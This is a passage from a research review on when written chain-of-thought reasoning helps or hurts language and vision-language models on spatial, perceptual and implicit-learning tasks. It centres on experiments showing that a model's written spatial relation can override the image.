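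*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the grammar result to tests of implicit bias. It starts from the idea that these tests may draw on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammars, so reasoning might change models' results on them too. The grammar scores alone can't establish that link, since filler and distance could account for some of the loss.

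### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of either the grammar task or the face task on models released in 2025 or 2026. A clean repeat would be difficult because models often reason even when asked for a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate model they tested gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over the direct answers they requested, but 16.0 over the ones they forced. The 10-token limit in the 2024 experiments avoided this problem, but it would not stop the hidden reasoning of current flagship models.

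The closest newer test on grammars is in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025). The model reads a string in which a 0 or 1 after each letter shows whether the string so far belongs to a hidden language, and it predicts the last digit. With chain of thought, GPT-4o fell from 83.7% to 67.8%, about what it would have scored by always giving the more common digit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.9% to 74.2%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 83.6% whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model and may have reasoned under both prompts, so this result isn't evidence that reasoning has become harmless. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 88.7% when it answered directly, higher than GPT-5.

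GPT-5 did much better when Gupta and colleagues told it what kind of rule had produced the digits, a machine with three states. It then reached 96.7%, as good as an exhaustive search of all such machines. GPT-4o stayed at 67.8% with the same hint. Reasoning in words can evidently work very well on hidden grammars if the model starts with the right idea and can work out the details.

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, also used artificial grammars and gave the models feedback after each string. GPT-4o was more accurate than o3-mini, a reasoning model, but the evidence for this was moderate and the comparison was again between two different models. In another experiment, where the models learned plural endings in an invented language, o3-mini behaved more like human adults than GPT-4o did.

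Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest newer evidence on faces in *VLMs Need Words*. They tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of Gemma 3, both open-weight families released in 2025. Each model had to match a marked face in one picture to one of four faces in another. With artificial faces of strangers, chain of thought lowered the accuracy of all five models, but only by 0.5 to 3.7 points, compared with 11 to 14 points for three of the commercial models of 2024. With celebrities the models could name, the effect ranged from a loss of 17.9 points to a gain of 2.9. The largest loss was therefore on faces the model could name, which doesn't fit well with the view that words do harm when names are missing.

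Names made a much clearer difference with shapes. On stars, circles and other familiar shapes, chain of thought raised the smallest Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 54.1% to 97.3%, since the model could write "star" and then look for another star. On random squiggles, chain of thought lowered the largest Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.7%. In one trace, the smallest model described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and chose a wrong option because it matched that description.

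Describing the squiggles lowered accuracy by 1.7, 8.4 and 19.4 points across the three sizes of Qwen3-VL, with larger losses for the models that did better when answering directly. This resembles the result for the intermediate wine drinkers, who could taste more than they could describe, but the resemblance may be shallow. The smallest model scored 29.0% directly, only 4 points above chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The larger Gemma 3, which scored 40.2% directly, gained 2.7 points from describing the squiggles.

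## How much does written reasoning cost on visual and spatial questions?

Researchers chose most of the tasks in the last section because they expected chain of thought to do harm there. Broad benchmarks give a better idea of its usual effect on questions about pictures. They also let us distinguish two results that people often confuse. Writing out the reasoning may leave accuracy unchanged and only waste time and money, or it may lower accuracy, so that the model gets questions wrong that it would have got right by answering directly.

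### Thirteen spatial benchmarks

In the broadest comparison, *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, such as which object is nearer, how many objects there are, or which way something faces. Each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that also asked it to write out its thinking first. They report that this chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy by 3% on average.

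That figure seems to be a relative loss. Across the eight general-purpose models in the paper's main table, chain of thought lowers accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points, or about 3.5% of the score with the plain prompt. The three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, each lost between 2.6 and 3.0 points, so the larger models lost about as much as the smallest. GPT-4o gained half a point. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 38.3% with the plain prompt and 37.2% with chain of thought, but both scores are below the 38.8% expected from random guessing, so they don't show whether chain of thought hurt its performance.

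InternVL3.5-38B lost the most, 4.5 points, and more than half of that loss came from two benchmarks. On one of them, MMSIBench, its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.7% on the same questions even with a blank picture, so InternVL3.5-38B probably often failed to give a usable answer, which the scoring counts as wrong. Such failures are a problem for users, but they aren't evidence that writing made the model worse at perceiving images.

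The effect also depends on the benchmark. On BLINK, which covers depth, counting and location, chain of thought hurt eight of the nine models with published results, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost 7.6 points. On 3DSRBench, which covers positions and orientations in three dimensions, it helped six of the nine, though never by more than 2 points. GPT-4o gained slightly on average, but its changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.3. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since three of the benchmarks have fewer than 200 questions.

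### Models trained to reason about pictures

Eight of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained to reason step by step about images. With chain of thought, seven of the eight scored below the 62.7% that the original model reached with the plain prompt, but the gaps varied widely. ThinkLite and GThinker were within 0.2 points of the original, so their training didn't help. R1-Onevision scored only 46.9%, but it did hardly any better with the plain prompt (47.8%), so writing out reasoning before the answer can't explain its low score. Its training had evidently made it worse at these questions with either prompt.

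With chain of thought, the original model scored 59.7%, and six of the eight reasoning-trained models beat that. So in most cases the training did improve the written reasoning, recovering some or nearly all of the accuracy the original model lost when it used chain of thought. Only Vision-G1 beat the original model's plain-prompt score, by 0.6 points.

Six of the eight models also did slightly better, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, when Kancheti and colleagues left out the request to reason. GThinker dropped 23 points because, without its usual prompt, it often produced only line breaks. The plain prompt did not forbid reasoning, and Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason without being asked. The true gap between writing out reasoning and not doing so could therefore be larger than these figures.

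### Commercial models

The paper's title makes a general claim about multimodal models, but its own table of commercial models doesn't support it.

| | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40% | 67.79% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

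Three of the five models improved and two got worse, and differences this small could easily be chance. It is reasonable to conclude that asking for chain of thought did not help these models.

Even that conclusion is uncertain for the three GPT-5 models, because the plain prompt may have removed only the visible part of their reasoning. The same problem affects Kancheti and colleagues' explanation that commercial models escape the harm because their traces are shorter. They found that a typical GPT-5-mini trace had about 350 characters, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But those 350 characters may be only the end of a much longer hidden process.

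### Questions about a blank picture

Kancheti and colleagues also tested whether models would describe things that were not there. They replaced every picture with a plain grey image of the same size and kept the questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then scored about the 38.8% expected by chance, but seven of the eight reasoning-trained models scored slightly higher, between 41% and 44%. These seven were apparently using clues in the wording and general knowledge about how scenes tend to look.

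The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time with the plain prompt and only 43.4% of the time with chain of thought. Of the eight reasoning-trained models, only VL-Rethinker exceeded 43.4%, scoring 47.7%, while the others scored between 5.6% and 36.0%. In one trace, ViGoRL was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance was at the bottom of the image, gave its pixel coordinates, and answered "below".

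Some of the low scores may come from the instructions, since ViGoRL's standard prompt includes an instruction to pick the most relevant option when the answer is unclear. That can't explain the 33-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the same questions and options under both prompts. Asking that model to reason made it much more likely to answer without evidence.

This is the opposite of what happened with people, who were reluctant to choose anyone at a line-up after describing the robber. If writing makes these models less inclined to say that they can't tell, reluctance can't explain their lower scores.

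The test shows that a detailed trace, even one with coordinates, is weak evidence that the model saw anything. It does not measure how well a model uses a real picture, since a model that invents a cave when given no image might still describe a visible cave correctly.

### Training with and without reasoning

A model might do badly with chain of thought because it has learned to reason mainly about text. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on visual tasks fixes this. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes higher-reward responses more likely. One version of each model had to write its reasoning before answering, and earned a reward for the right format as well as the right answer. The other had to answer directly and earned a reward only if its whole output matched the correct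 answer.

| Test | Size of Qwen2-VL | Trained to reason first | Trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, 11 datasets | 2B | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| Counting, depth, distance and relations (CV-Bench) | 2B | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| | 7B | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 2B | 52.5% | 70.9% |
| | 7B | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 2B | 44.9% | 48.8% |
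| | 7B | 64.6% | 59.1% |

Reasoning clearly hurt the smaller model on CV-Bench but made almost no difference to the larger one. Reasoning helped the larger model with mathematics, as one would expect. Both models did much better on the puzzles without reasoning, which is more surprising because the puzzles ask for the rule behind a pattern of shapes or numbers.

In these experiments, writing could interfere with the model's answer during the test or make the model learn less during training. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave the models trained with reasoning an empty reasoning block at test time, so that they answered immediately. The larger model's score on the puzzles rose from 66.6% to 76.9%, so writing during the test accounted for about 10 of the 14 points it had lost. The smaller model's score on CV-Bench rose only from 70.4% to 71.7%, so most of its 6-point loss must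 have come from learning less during training.

Another version of the models answered first and reasoned afterwards, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. This version of the smaller model scored 73.7% on CV-Bench, still 3 points below the version that never reasoned. Li and colleagues suggest that having to reason before answering slows learning. They also found that the smaller model's reasoning was often trivial. On classification, for example, it might write only that the picture was a photo of a particular class.

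When the models could choose whether to reason, the smaller one never did. The larger one always reasoned on mathematics, almost always on CV-Bench and never on the puzzles. Its accuracy on all three tests matched or came close to that of the better of the two fixed methods.

Training with and without reasoning gave closer results when the task was to find the object that a phrase described. After 600 training steps, the two methods were within a point of each other on all three tests that resembled the training data, and reasoning was ahead by 1.4 points on a fourth test with different data. The main drawback of reasoning was often the extra time. Training on a set of everyday photographs took 1,587 minutes with reasoning and 94 without.

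The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the results changed a lot between 2 and 7 billion, so they are a poor guide to how the same training would affect a much larger model.

### Clicking on a screen

Software agents that operate a computer have to turn an instruction such as "open the settings" into a point on the screen. This is close to a purely nonverbal task, since the output is a pair of coordinates. In *GUI-G²*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do it with and without reasoning. On ScreenSpot-v2, a standard test of clicking, the model was right 88.7% of the time with reasoning and 93.3% without it. The untrained model scored 88.8%. Reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by 4.6 points compared with direct answering, which cancelled the benefit of the training but left the model about as accurate as it was before.

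Tang and colleagues conclude that reasoning significantly harms clicking. *GTA1* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a different reward, in which reasoning raised accuracy on the same test from 92.4% to 93.2%. But it lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 46.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses crowded professional software, and from 67.7% to 67.0% on a third test. The versions with and without reasoning often succeeded on different examples, which *GTA1* attributes to unstable training. A difference of a few points between two training runs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

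Writing more may also make models less accurate. *GUI-Libra* (2026) found that models clicked less accurately when they wrote longer responses. Difficult screens could produce both long responses and wrong clicks, so this doesn't show that length was the cause. But training on full reasoning traces lowered accuracy substantially, while training on the same examples without the reasoning lowered it only slightly.

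Reasoning is more useful when the model has to work out which target the instruction means. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) compared instructions that name the target with instructions that locate it in relation to something else. Chain of thought made three models worse at following direct instructions, but it helped two of them with relational ones and hurt the third. In *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), developers trained a model to reason by describing the target in other ways, such as by its function or appearance, and report that this helped it click the right place.

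The effect of written reasoning also depends on whether the model receives new visual information as it works. The agent in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) moves a cursor, sees where it has landed, and corrects it. Its accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed its reasoning. Unlike an agent that makes a single click, it could notice a mistake each time it saw the screen again.

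Operating a device involves more than choosing the right click. In *GTA1*, an agent doing tasks on a simulated Android phone also had to keep track of its goal and what it had already done. A model trained with reasoning completed 44% of the tasks, compared with 39% for one trained without it, although they were about equally good at hitting a given target. Even so, many steps don't need reasoning. On another set of phone tasks, *Think or Not?* (2025) found that 52.1% of a model's answers were correct with or without reasoning, and another 14.5% were correct only without it. Reasoning also made some wrong answers right, so the 14.5% is not a net loss.

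### Does a longer trace draw the model away from the picture?

Attention is the part of a Transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) measured attention while models reasoned about pictures on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of written tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising until it dominated.

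*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) made a model reason for longer by changing its internal states, and found that its attention to the image fell further. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that models trained to reason also attend less to the image than the models they came from.

These measurements fit the idea that writing weakens the model's access to the picture, but they don't establish it. Attention weights add up to one, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows, whatever the text contains. A model may also need the picture less once it has written down the relevant facts. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, note that attention to the image also fades in ordinary vision-language models, so the fading can't distinguish reasoning models from them. They found that reasoning models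 invented details mainly in associative steps, where the text moves from what is in the picture to related ideas. Swapping the picture while keeping the text fixed would test the model's access to the picture more directly.

### Extra reasoning in late 2026

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2024 and 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 groups of four close variants. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, so one mistake in 16 attempts counts as failure. This magnifies small differences in accuracy. If attempts were independent, a model that was right 99% of the time would score 85%, and one right 98% of the time would score 72%.

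Kelly and colleagues ran each model at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort they tested. The table shows the average change in score and the change for three of the models.

| Type of prompt | Average change, 18 models | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | +23.2 | 57.2% → 98.3% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 85.5% → 93.3% |
| Reasoning and language | +17.5 | 88.9% → 88.9% | 63.1% → 83.7% | 88.9% → 83.7% |
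| Space and position | +14.7 | 72.3% → 90.1% | 67.9% → 73.1% | 50.4% → 62.4% |
| Vision | +3.8 | 83.7% → 90.2% | 66.8% → 69.9% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

On average, extra reasoning helped a little on the vision prompts, and far less than on text prompts. The vision prompts involve counting, colours, arrows, charts and reading text in pictures. Ten models improved on them with more reasoning and eight got worse. Five of those eight lost 1.5 points or less, which is best read as no change because there are only 51 groups of vision prompts, each worth about 2 points. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 14-point loss is harder to dismiss. Several of the largest gains came from models that had scored poorly at low effort, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which rose from 5.4% to 26.1%.

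All 18 models did better on the spatial prompts with more reasoning, which doesn't fit the claim that reasoning makes models worse at spatial questions. Some of these prompts are text only, such as tracking an object through a series of moves, and written steps should help there. The comparison was also between less reasoning and more, so it can't show how the models would do with none. Still, it would be wrong to assume that current models have the same losses as the older open-weight ones.

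The types of mistake help explain why more reasoning did so little for vision. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and 73% were classified as errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The benchmark includes only prompts that some model had failed, so it may overstate how often current models misperceive ordinary pictures. Similarly, in another benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53% of failures across 24 models were errors of perception and 41% were errors about what the picture implied, such as who someone was. Only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning, the type that longer reasoning would be most likely to reduce.

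Strong models may not need much reasoning for simpler spatial judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort was more accurate than people on every type of spatial question about real images, though people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, however, people did better than all the untuned models.

Reasoning helped one of two Google models much more than the other. With no reasoning tokens, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on the vision prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its score roughly doubled to 30.5% at low effort, where it used about 1,000 tokens, and did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model, scored 66.9% with no reported reasoning tokens and 66.7% at high effort. Neither model was told to omit its working from the visible reply, so even without reasoning tokens, they may have written out a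 few steps before some answers.

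## How does a written sentence override the image?

Zhang tested three explanations for why writing text makes VLMs worse at spatial questions: the extra tokens, weaker access to the picture, and the meaning of the text. The tests covered 15 open-weight models and six commercial ones, and the results for the open-weight models point to the meaning of the text. Once a model writes a relation such as "the square is in front of the circle", its answer follows that sentence and hardly depends on the picture.

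Zhang divides the process into three stages. First, the model writes a relation, which may be false. It then relies on the text instead of the picture. Finally, it turns the text into an answer, sometimes incorrectly even when the relation is true.

### Pictures of overlapping shapes

Most of the experiments use pictures of two overlapping shapes and questions such as "Is the square in front of the circle?" The front shape hides part of the other, and this is the only clue that is always reliable. Many of the pictures have a twin with the same layout but the other shape in front. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both twins, so it gets exactly one right.

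Height and size can also suggest which shape is closer, because in photographs taken at eye level, things lower in the frame are usually nearer, and nearer things look larger. In a balanced set of 1,600 questions, neither height nor drawn size predicts which shape is in front. In a second set, of 800 questions about twins, the front shape is never larger. In a third, the large-front set, the front shape is always larger, and choosing the shape with more visible area would be right on 98.4% of the set's 431 pictures.

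Most of the seven main models made little use of the overlap when they answered directly. Four chose the lower shape on 85% to 96% of the balanced questions, so they scored 52% to 64%. Only Molmo-7B-D (88.2%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (78.9%) clearly relied on the overlap.

### Ruling out length and forgetting

On a wider pool of 2,850 questions, many about photographs, CoT significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Part of this drop came from the large-front pictures. When those were excluded, CoT lowered the accuracy of three models and raised that of one.

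Filler as long as the model's own text lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points when it came right before the answer. When Zhang ended the model's turn after the filler, to stop the model from favouring one option letter, every model stayed within 2.3 points of its accuracy when answering directly. Filler did more harm in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, where it came between the answer and a list of examples the model had to learn from.

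Showing the picture again recovered at most 0.8 points, and repeating the question as well recovered at most 1.5. If the text had made the model lose track of the picture, showing it again should have helped more. But these texts were short, averaging about 50 to 220 tokens depending on the model, so the result doesn't rule out forgetting over thousands of tokens.

### Stage one: the model writes a false relation

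To find where a text went wrong, Zhang cut it off after each sentence, asked the model for the answer, and recorded the probability of the correct option. On questions that a model got right when answering directly but wrong with CoT, this probability averaged about 0.73 until shortly before one sentence, where it fell below 0.5 and stayed there. Zhang calls that sentence the commit sentence.

Zhang defines the commit sentence by the fall in probability, so the content of these sentences is more informative than the fall itself. In the seven main models, 69% to 89% of commit sentences stated a spatial relation, more than expected from their position in the text. Two AI judges compared a sample of these sentences with the pictures in the large-front set. Of the commit sentences they could judge, 88.0% contradicted the picture, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from texts that led to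 correct answers.

A false sentence doesn't always change the answer immediately. Qwen3-VL-8B had already written a false relation before the commit sentence in 58% of 120 failed texts. The earlier sentence lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.4 points on average, while the commit sentence lowered it by 91. Earlier sentences mostly described how the shapes overlapped, whereas 71% of the commit sentences used an explicit depth word such as "in front".

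Writing also changes which visual clues affect a model's answer. Zhang estimated how many percentage points each clue added to the chance that a model would judge a given shape to be in front. The table shows the estimates for three models on the balanced set, where only overlap is a valid clue.

| | Clue | Direct answer | Written relation | Answer after CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Height | 69.2 | −4.6 | 16.1 |
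| | Overlap | 28.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Height | 5.0 | −12.4 | −12.2 |
| | Overlap | 92.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Molmo-7B-D | Height | 14.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| | Overlap | 75.5 | 86.6 | 51.7 |

Writing stopped InternVL3-8B from wrongly relying on height and made it rely more on the overlap. Qwen3-VL-32B already used the overlap almost perfectly, and writing made it do so less reliably, which lowered its accuracy from 96.3% to 90.3%. Molmo-7B-D wrote more accurate relations than its direct answers implied, but lost that advantage when it answered. Writing reduced the reliance on height in all 13 open-weight models that Zhang tested this way.

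A model may write a false relation even though its internal activity still contains the true one. Zhang tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the true depth order from the model's internal activity at the word that stated the relation. The probe compared only texts that made the same claim, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting the claim. Its balanced accuracy in three models was 0.88 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

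That resembles the finding that people's visual memory of a face can remain after they describe it. But the probe doesn't show that the model could use this information. Pushing the model's activity in the direction the probe found produced no net gain in accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the probe scored 0.82 with the real picture and 0.76 with a plain grey one, so much of what it detected in that model must have come from the text.

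### Stage two: the text takes over

To test for text lock-in, Zhang kept each model's text fixed, removed its concluding sentence, and swapped the picture.

One test asked left-right questions about 151 photographs. Mirroring a photograph reverses the correct answer but leaves the scene looking natural. The image effect averaged 69.6 points across the seven models when they answered directly, but 3.4 points when their own text was held fixed. The text contained a false relation in 125 cases, and the models corrected none of them.

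The image effect also fell sharply for the models that could read overlapping shapes. It dropped from 76.5 to 8.9 points in Molmo-7B-D, from 62.3 to 8.4 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 92.8 to 0.1 in Qwen3-VL-32B. The 0.1 figure exaggerates the lock-in because some concluding phrases remained in the text. When Zhang removed those too, the effect was 24.2 points, still far below 92.8. The other models had image effects of only 3 to 27 points when answering directly, so we can learn less about them from this test.

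The image's influence seems to fade within a few sentences. In texts by Qwen3-VL-32B that led to correct answers, the image effect was 70.8 points just before the first true relation, 32.6 just after it, and 9.6 two sentences later.

Zhang also replaced the first relation the model wrote with the true one and let the model continue. In five of six models, this raised accuracy to between 14.3 and 34.9 points above direct answering. This can't be used as a fix, because the experimenter has to know the answer, but it shows that the sentence affects the result. Replacing the relation with a neutral sentence didn't help, because the models introduced new errors about as often. Correcting the first relation but leaving the rest of the text unchanged helped little, because the correction works mainly through what the model writes after it. Accuracy on the questions that CoT had got wrong was then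 at most 16.5%.

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a text have this influence. They had 16 VLMs reason about a picture, mostly diagrams in math problems, then gave each model its old reasoning with a similar picture that had a different answer. Deleting sentences with evidence, such as observations and measurements, raised the share of correct answers by 43.8 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the final answer barely changed which answer the models preferred. Like the filler test, this suggests that the text's content matters more than its length.

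The old text could still influence a model even after it had switched to the correct new answer. When Fan and colleagues deleted the supporting evidence from the model's new reasoning, it went back to the old answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% for models that had never been given the old text.

### Stage three: a true relation leads to a wrong answer

Suppose a model correctly writes "the square is in front of the circle". It can answer "Is the square in front of the circle?" by repeating what it wrote, but to answer "Is the circle behind the square?" it has to recognise that both describe the same arrangement. After writing a true relation, the models answered incorrectly on 29.5% of such converse questions but only 2.4% of questions that directly restated it.

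Molmo-7B-D was especially bad at answering converse questions. When Zhang inserted a true relation, the model answered 99.0% of direct restatements correctly but 17.1% of converse questions. This helps explain why it was the only model that did worse when its first relation was corrected than when it answered directly.

Across the three sets of shape questions, the seven models gave 3,014 wrong answers with CoT that they got right without it. Zhang classified each of these errors by the last relation in the CoT text, excluding the conclusion.

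| | Lost answers | False relation | True relation, wrong answer | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 470 | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 365 | 64% | 22% | 15% |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 177 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| All seven | 3,014 | 56.6% | 23.8% | 19.6% |

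The most common false relation was a misreading of the overlap, which accounted for 37.9% of all losses. In about 70% of the false relations, the model affirmed what the question asked. For example, when asked whether the circle was in front, the model tended to write that it was.

The classification depends partly on what counts as the conclusion. Many of Molmo-7B-D's texts state a true relation and then a false one in the last sentence. If the last sentence is taken as the conclusion, most of the model's losses move to the "false relation" column. CoT also corrected 2,502 answers that were wrong under direct answering, and 75.3% of the texts for those answers ended in a true relation.

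Of the three explanations for verbal overshadowing in people, reliance on the content of the description fits these results best. Most losses follow false sentences, and a true sentence usually prevents them. Reluctance to choose can't be the cause, because the models had to pick one of two options. The third explanation, a shift in processing, has some support because the weights of height and overlap changed in a way that looks somewhat like one.

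### Adding up the gains and losses

Whether CoT helps depends on how accurate the written relations are and how the model uses them. Let D be the accuracy of direct answering and W the share of written relations that are true. Let a_T be how often the answer agrees with a true relation, and a_F how often it agrees with a false one. With two options, a model using CoT can be right by following a true relation or by departing from a false one:

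CoT accuracy = W × a_T + (1 − W) × (1 − a_F)

Subtracting D and rearranging gives:

CoT accuracy − D = (W − D) + A

A = (1 − a_F) × (1 − W) − (1 − a_T) × W

W − D is the advantage of the written relations over direct answers. A, the answer-step term, is the share of answers the model gets right by departing from false relations minus the share it gets wrong by departing from true ones. If the answers always followed the written relations, A would be zero.

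The table works this out for InternVL3-8B.

| | Balanced set | Large-front set |
|---|---|---|
| Direct accuracy (D) | 64.5% | 92.4% |
| True written relations (W) | 76.9% | 63.9% |
| W − D | +12.4 | −28.5 |
| Answer agrees with a true relation (a_T) | 81.7% | 97.8% |
| Answer agrees with a false relation (a_F) | 66.5% | 87.5% |
| Answer-step term (A) | −6.3 | +3.1 |
| Change where the model wrote a relation | +6.1 | −25.4 |
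| Change on all questions | +4.8 | −23.9 |

On the balanced set, the model gained 7.7 points (0.335 × 0.231) by departing from false relations but lost 14.1 points (0.183 × 0.769) by departing from true ones. The difference, after rounding, is the −6.3 in the table. The model's written relations were much more accurate than its direct answers, but it lost about half of that advantage in the answer step. On the large-front set, its direct answers were very accurate, probably because it could use size, and its written relations were far less accurate.

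The last two rows differ because the model didn't always write a relation. It wrote none on a third of the large-front questions, and its accuracy on those still fell by about 21 points, which the formula can't explain.

The formula is true by definition, so it would hold whatever the mechanism was. The finding that A was close to zero for most models on questions about depth in photographs is more informative. Across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, W − D alone matched the effect of CoT to within 1.3 points on average. But W comes from the same texts whose effect it is meant to explain, so the comparison requires first letting the model write and then grading the relations it states.

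Lock-in therefore does no harm when a model writes more accurately than it answers directly. MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, two open-weight models trained to reason, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points from thinking on the balanced set. When they wrote a false relation, their answers still agreed with it at least 94% of the time, but they wrote fewer false relations than their direct answers would imply.

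### Does the model stop looking?

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, attribute the override to weak attention to the picture. They let a model reason about one picture, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, and replaced the picture with a similar one. The accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. When a user asked it to check the picture again, its accuracy rose to 85.4%, and its attention to the picture increased about twice as much as after the sentence in its own reasoning.

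Doubling the attention to the picture in Qwen3-VL-8B raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8% in the version trained to reason and from 46.6% to 54.5% in the ordinary version, so attention evidently mattered.

A different test gives less support to this explanation. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) took questions that a model could already answer, inserted one false sentence at the start of its reasoning, and let it continue with the original picture. On everyday scenes, ten open-weight reasoning models reached the right answer in 50% of cases on average, compared with 94% after a neutral sentence. When a written description replaced the picture, they recovered from the false sentence in 86% of cases.

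In this test, the models that accepted the false sentence attended to the picture almost as much as those that recovered, and the two models examined more closely still attended to the object in question. Increasing attention to the picture changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

The two tests may disagree because they create different problems. Shi and colleagues changed the picture after long reasoning, and accuracy fell steadily as they kept more of that reasoning. Lyu and colleagues left the picture unchanged and added one false sentence at the start. They also ran the attention test on other models. Weak attention could therefore contribute to errors after long reasoning but not explain why a short false sentence overrides a picture the model is still using.

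The 50% recovery rate also shows that lock-in isn't permanent. Zhang asked for the answer as soon as the text ended, and the models almost never corrected a false relation. The models Lyu and colleagues tested could keep reasoning, so they had a chance to check. Recovery was higher on charts (69%) and mathematics (78%), where a false number can clash with other evidence, whereas a wrong wall colour is usually as plausible as the right one.

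*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) traces how evidence from a picture reaches the answer when it conflicts with what a model would otherwise predict. In 11 open-weight models, the evidence moved from the picture to the answer in the second half of the network, mostly through a few attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Measuring those heads while a model writes could show whether its text stops the evidence from reaching the answer or outweighs it.

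### Commercial models

CoT didn't significantly hurt any of the six commercial models on Zhang's shape questions. Five answered at least 99% of the 800 twin questions correctly, so Zhang made a harder set with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and extra shapes. Direct accuracy on that set ranged from about 60% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 96.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, and CoT changed it by −1.6 to +1.9 points.

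Hidden reasoning before the direct answers makes this comparison less clear. But for Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, CoT still wasn't significantly worse than direct answering with reasoning turned off.

The differences were larger when Zhang gave each model its own earlier text, without the conclusion, and swapped the picture. The table shows the image effects in points, and the direct answers were produced at the lowest reasoning setting available.

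| | Balanced set, direct | Balanced set, own text fixed | Hard set, direct | Hard set, own text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 99.3 | 4.7 | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.0 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| HY4 | 76.7 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 4.1 |

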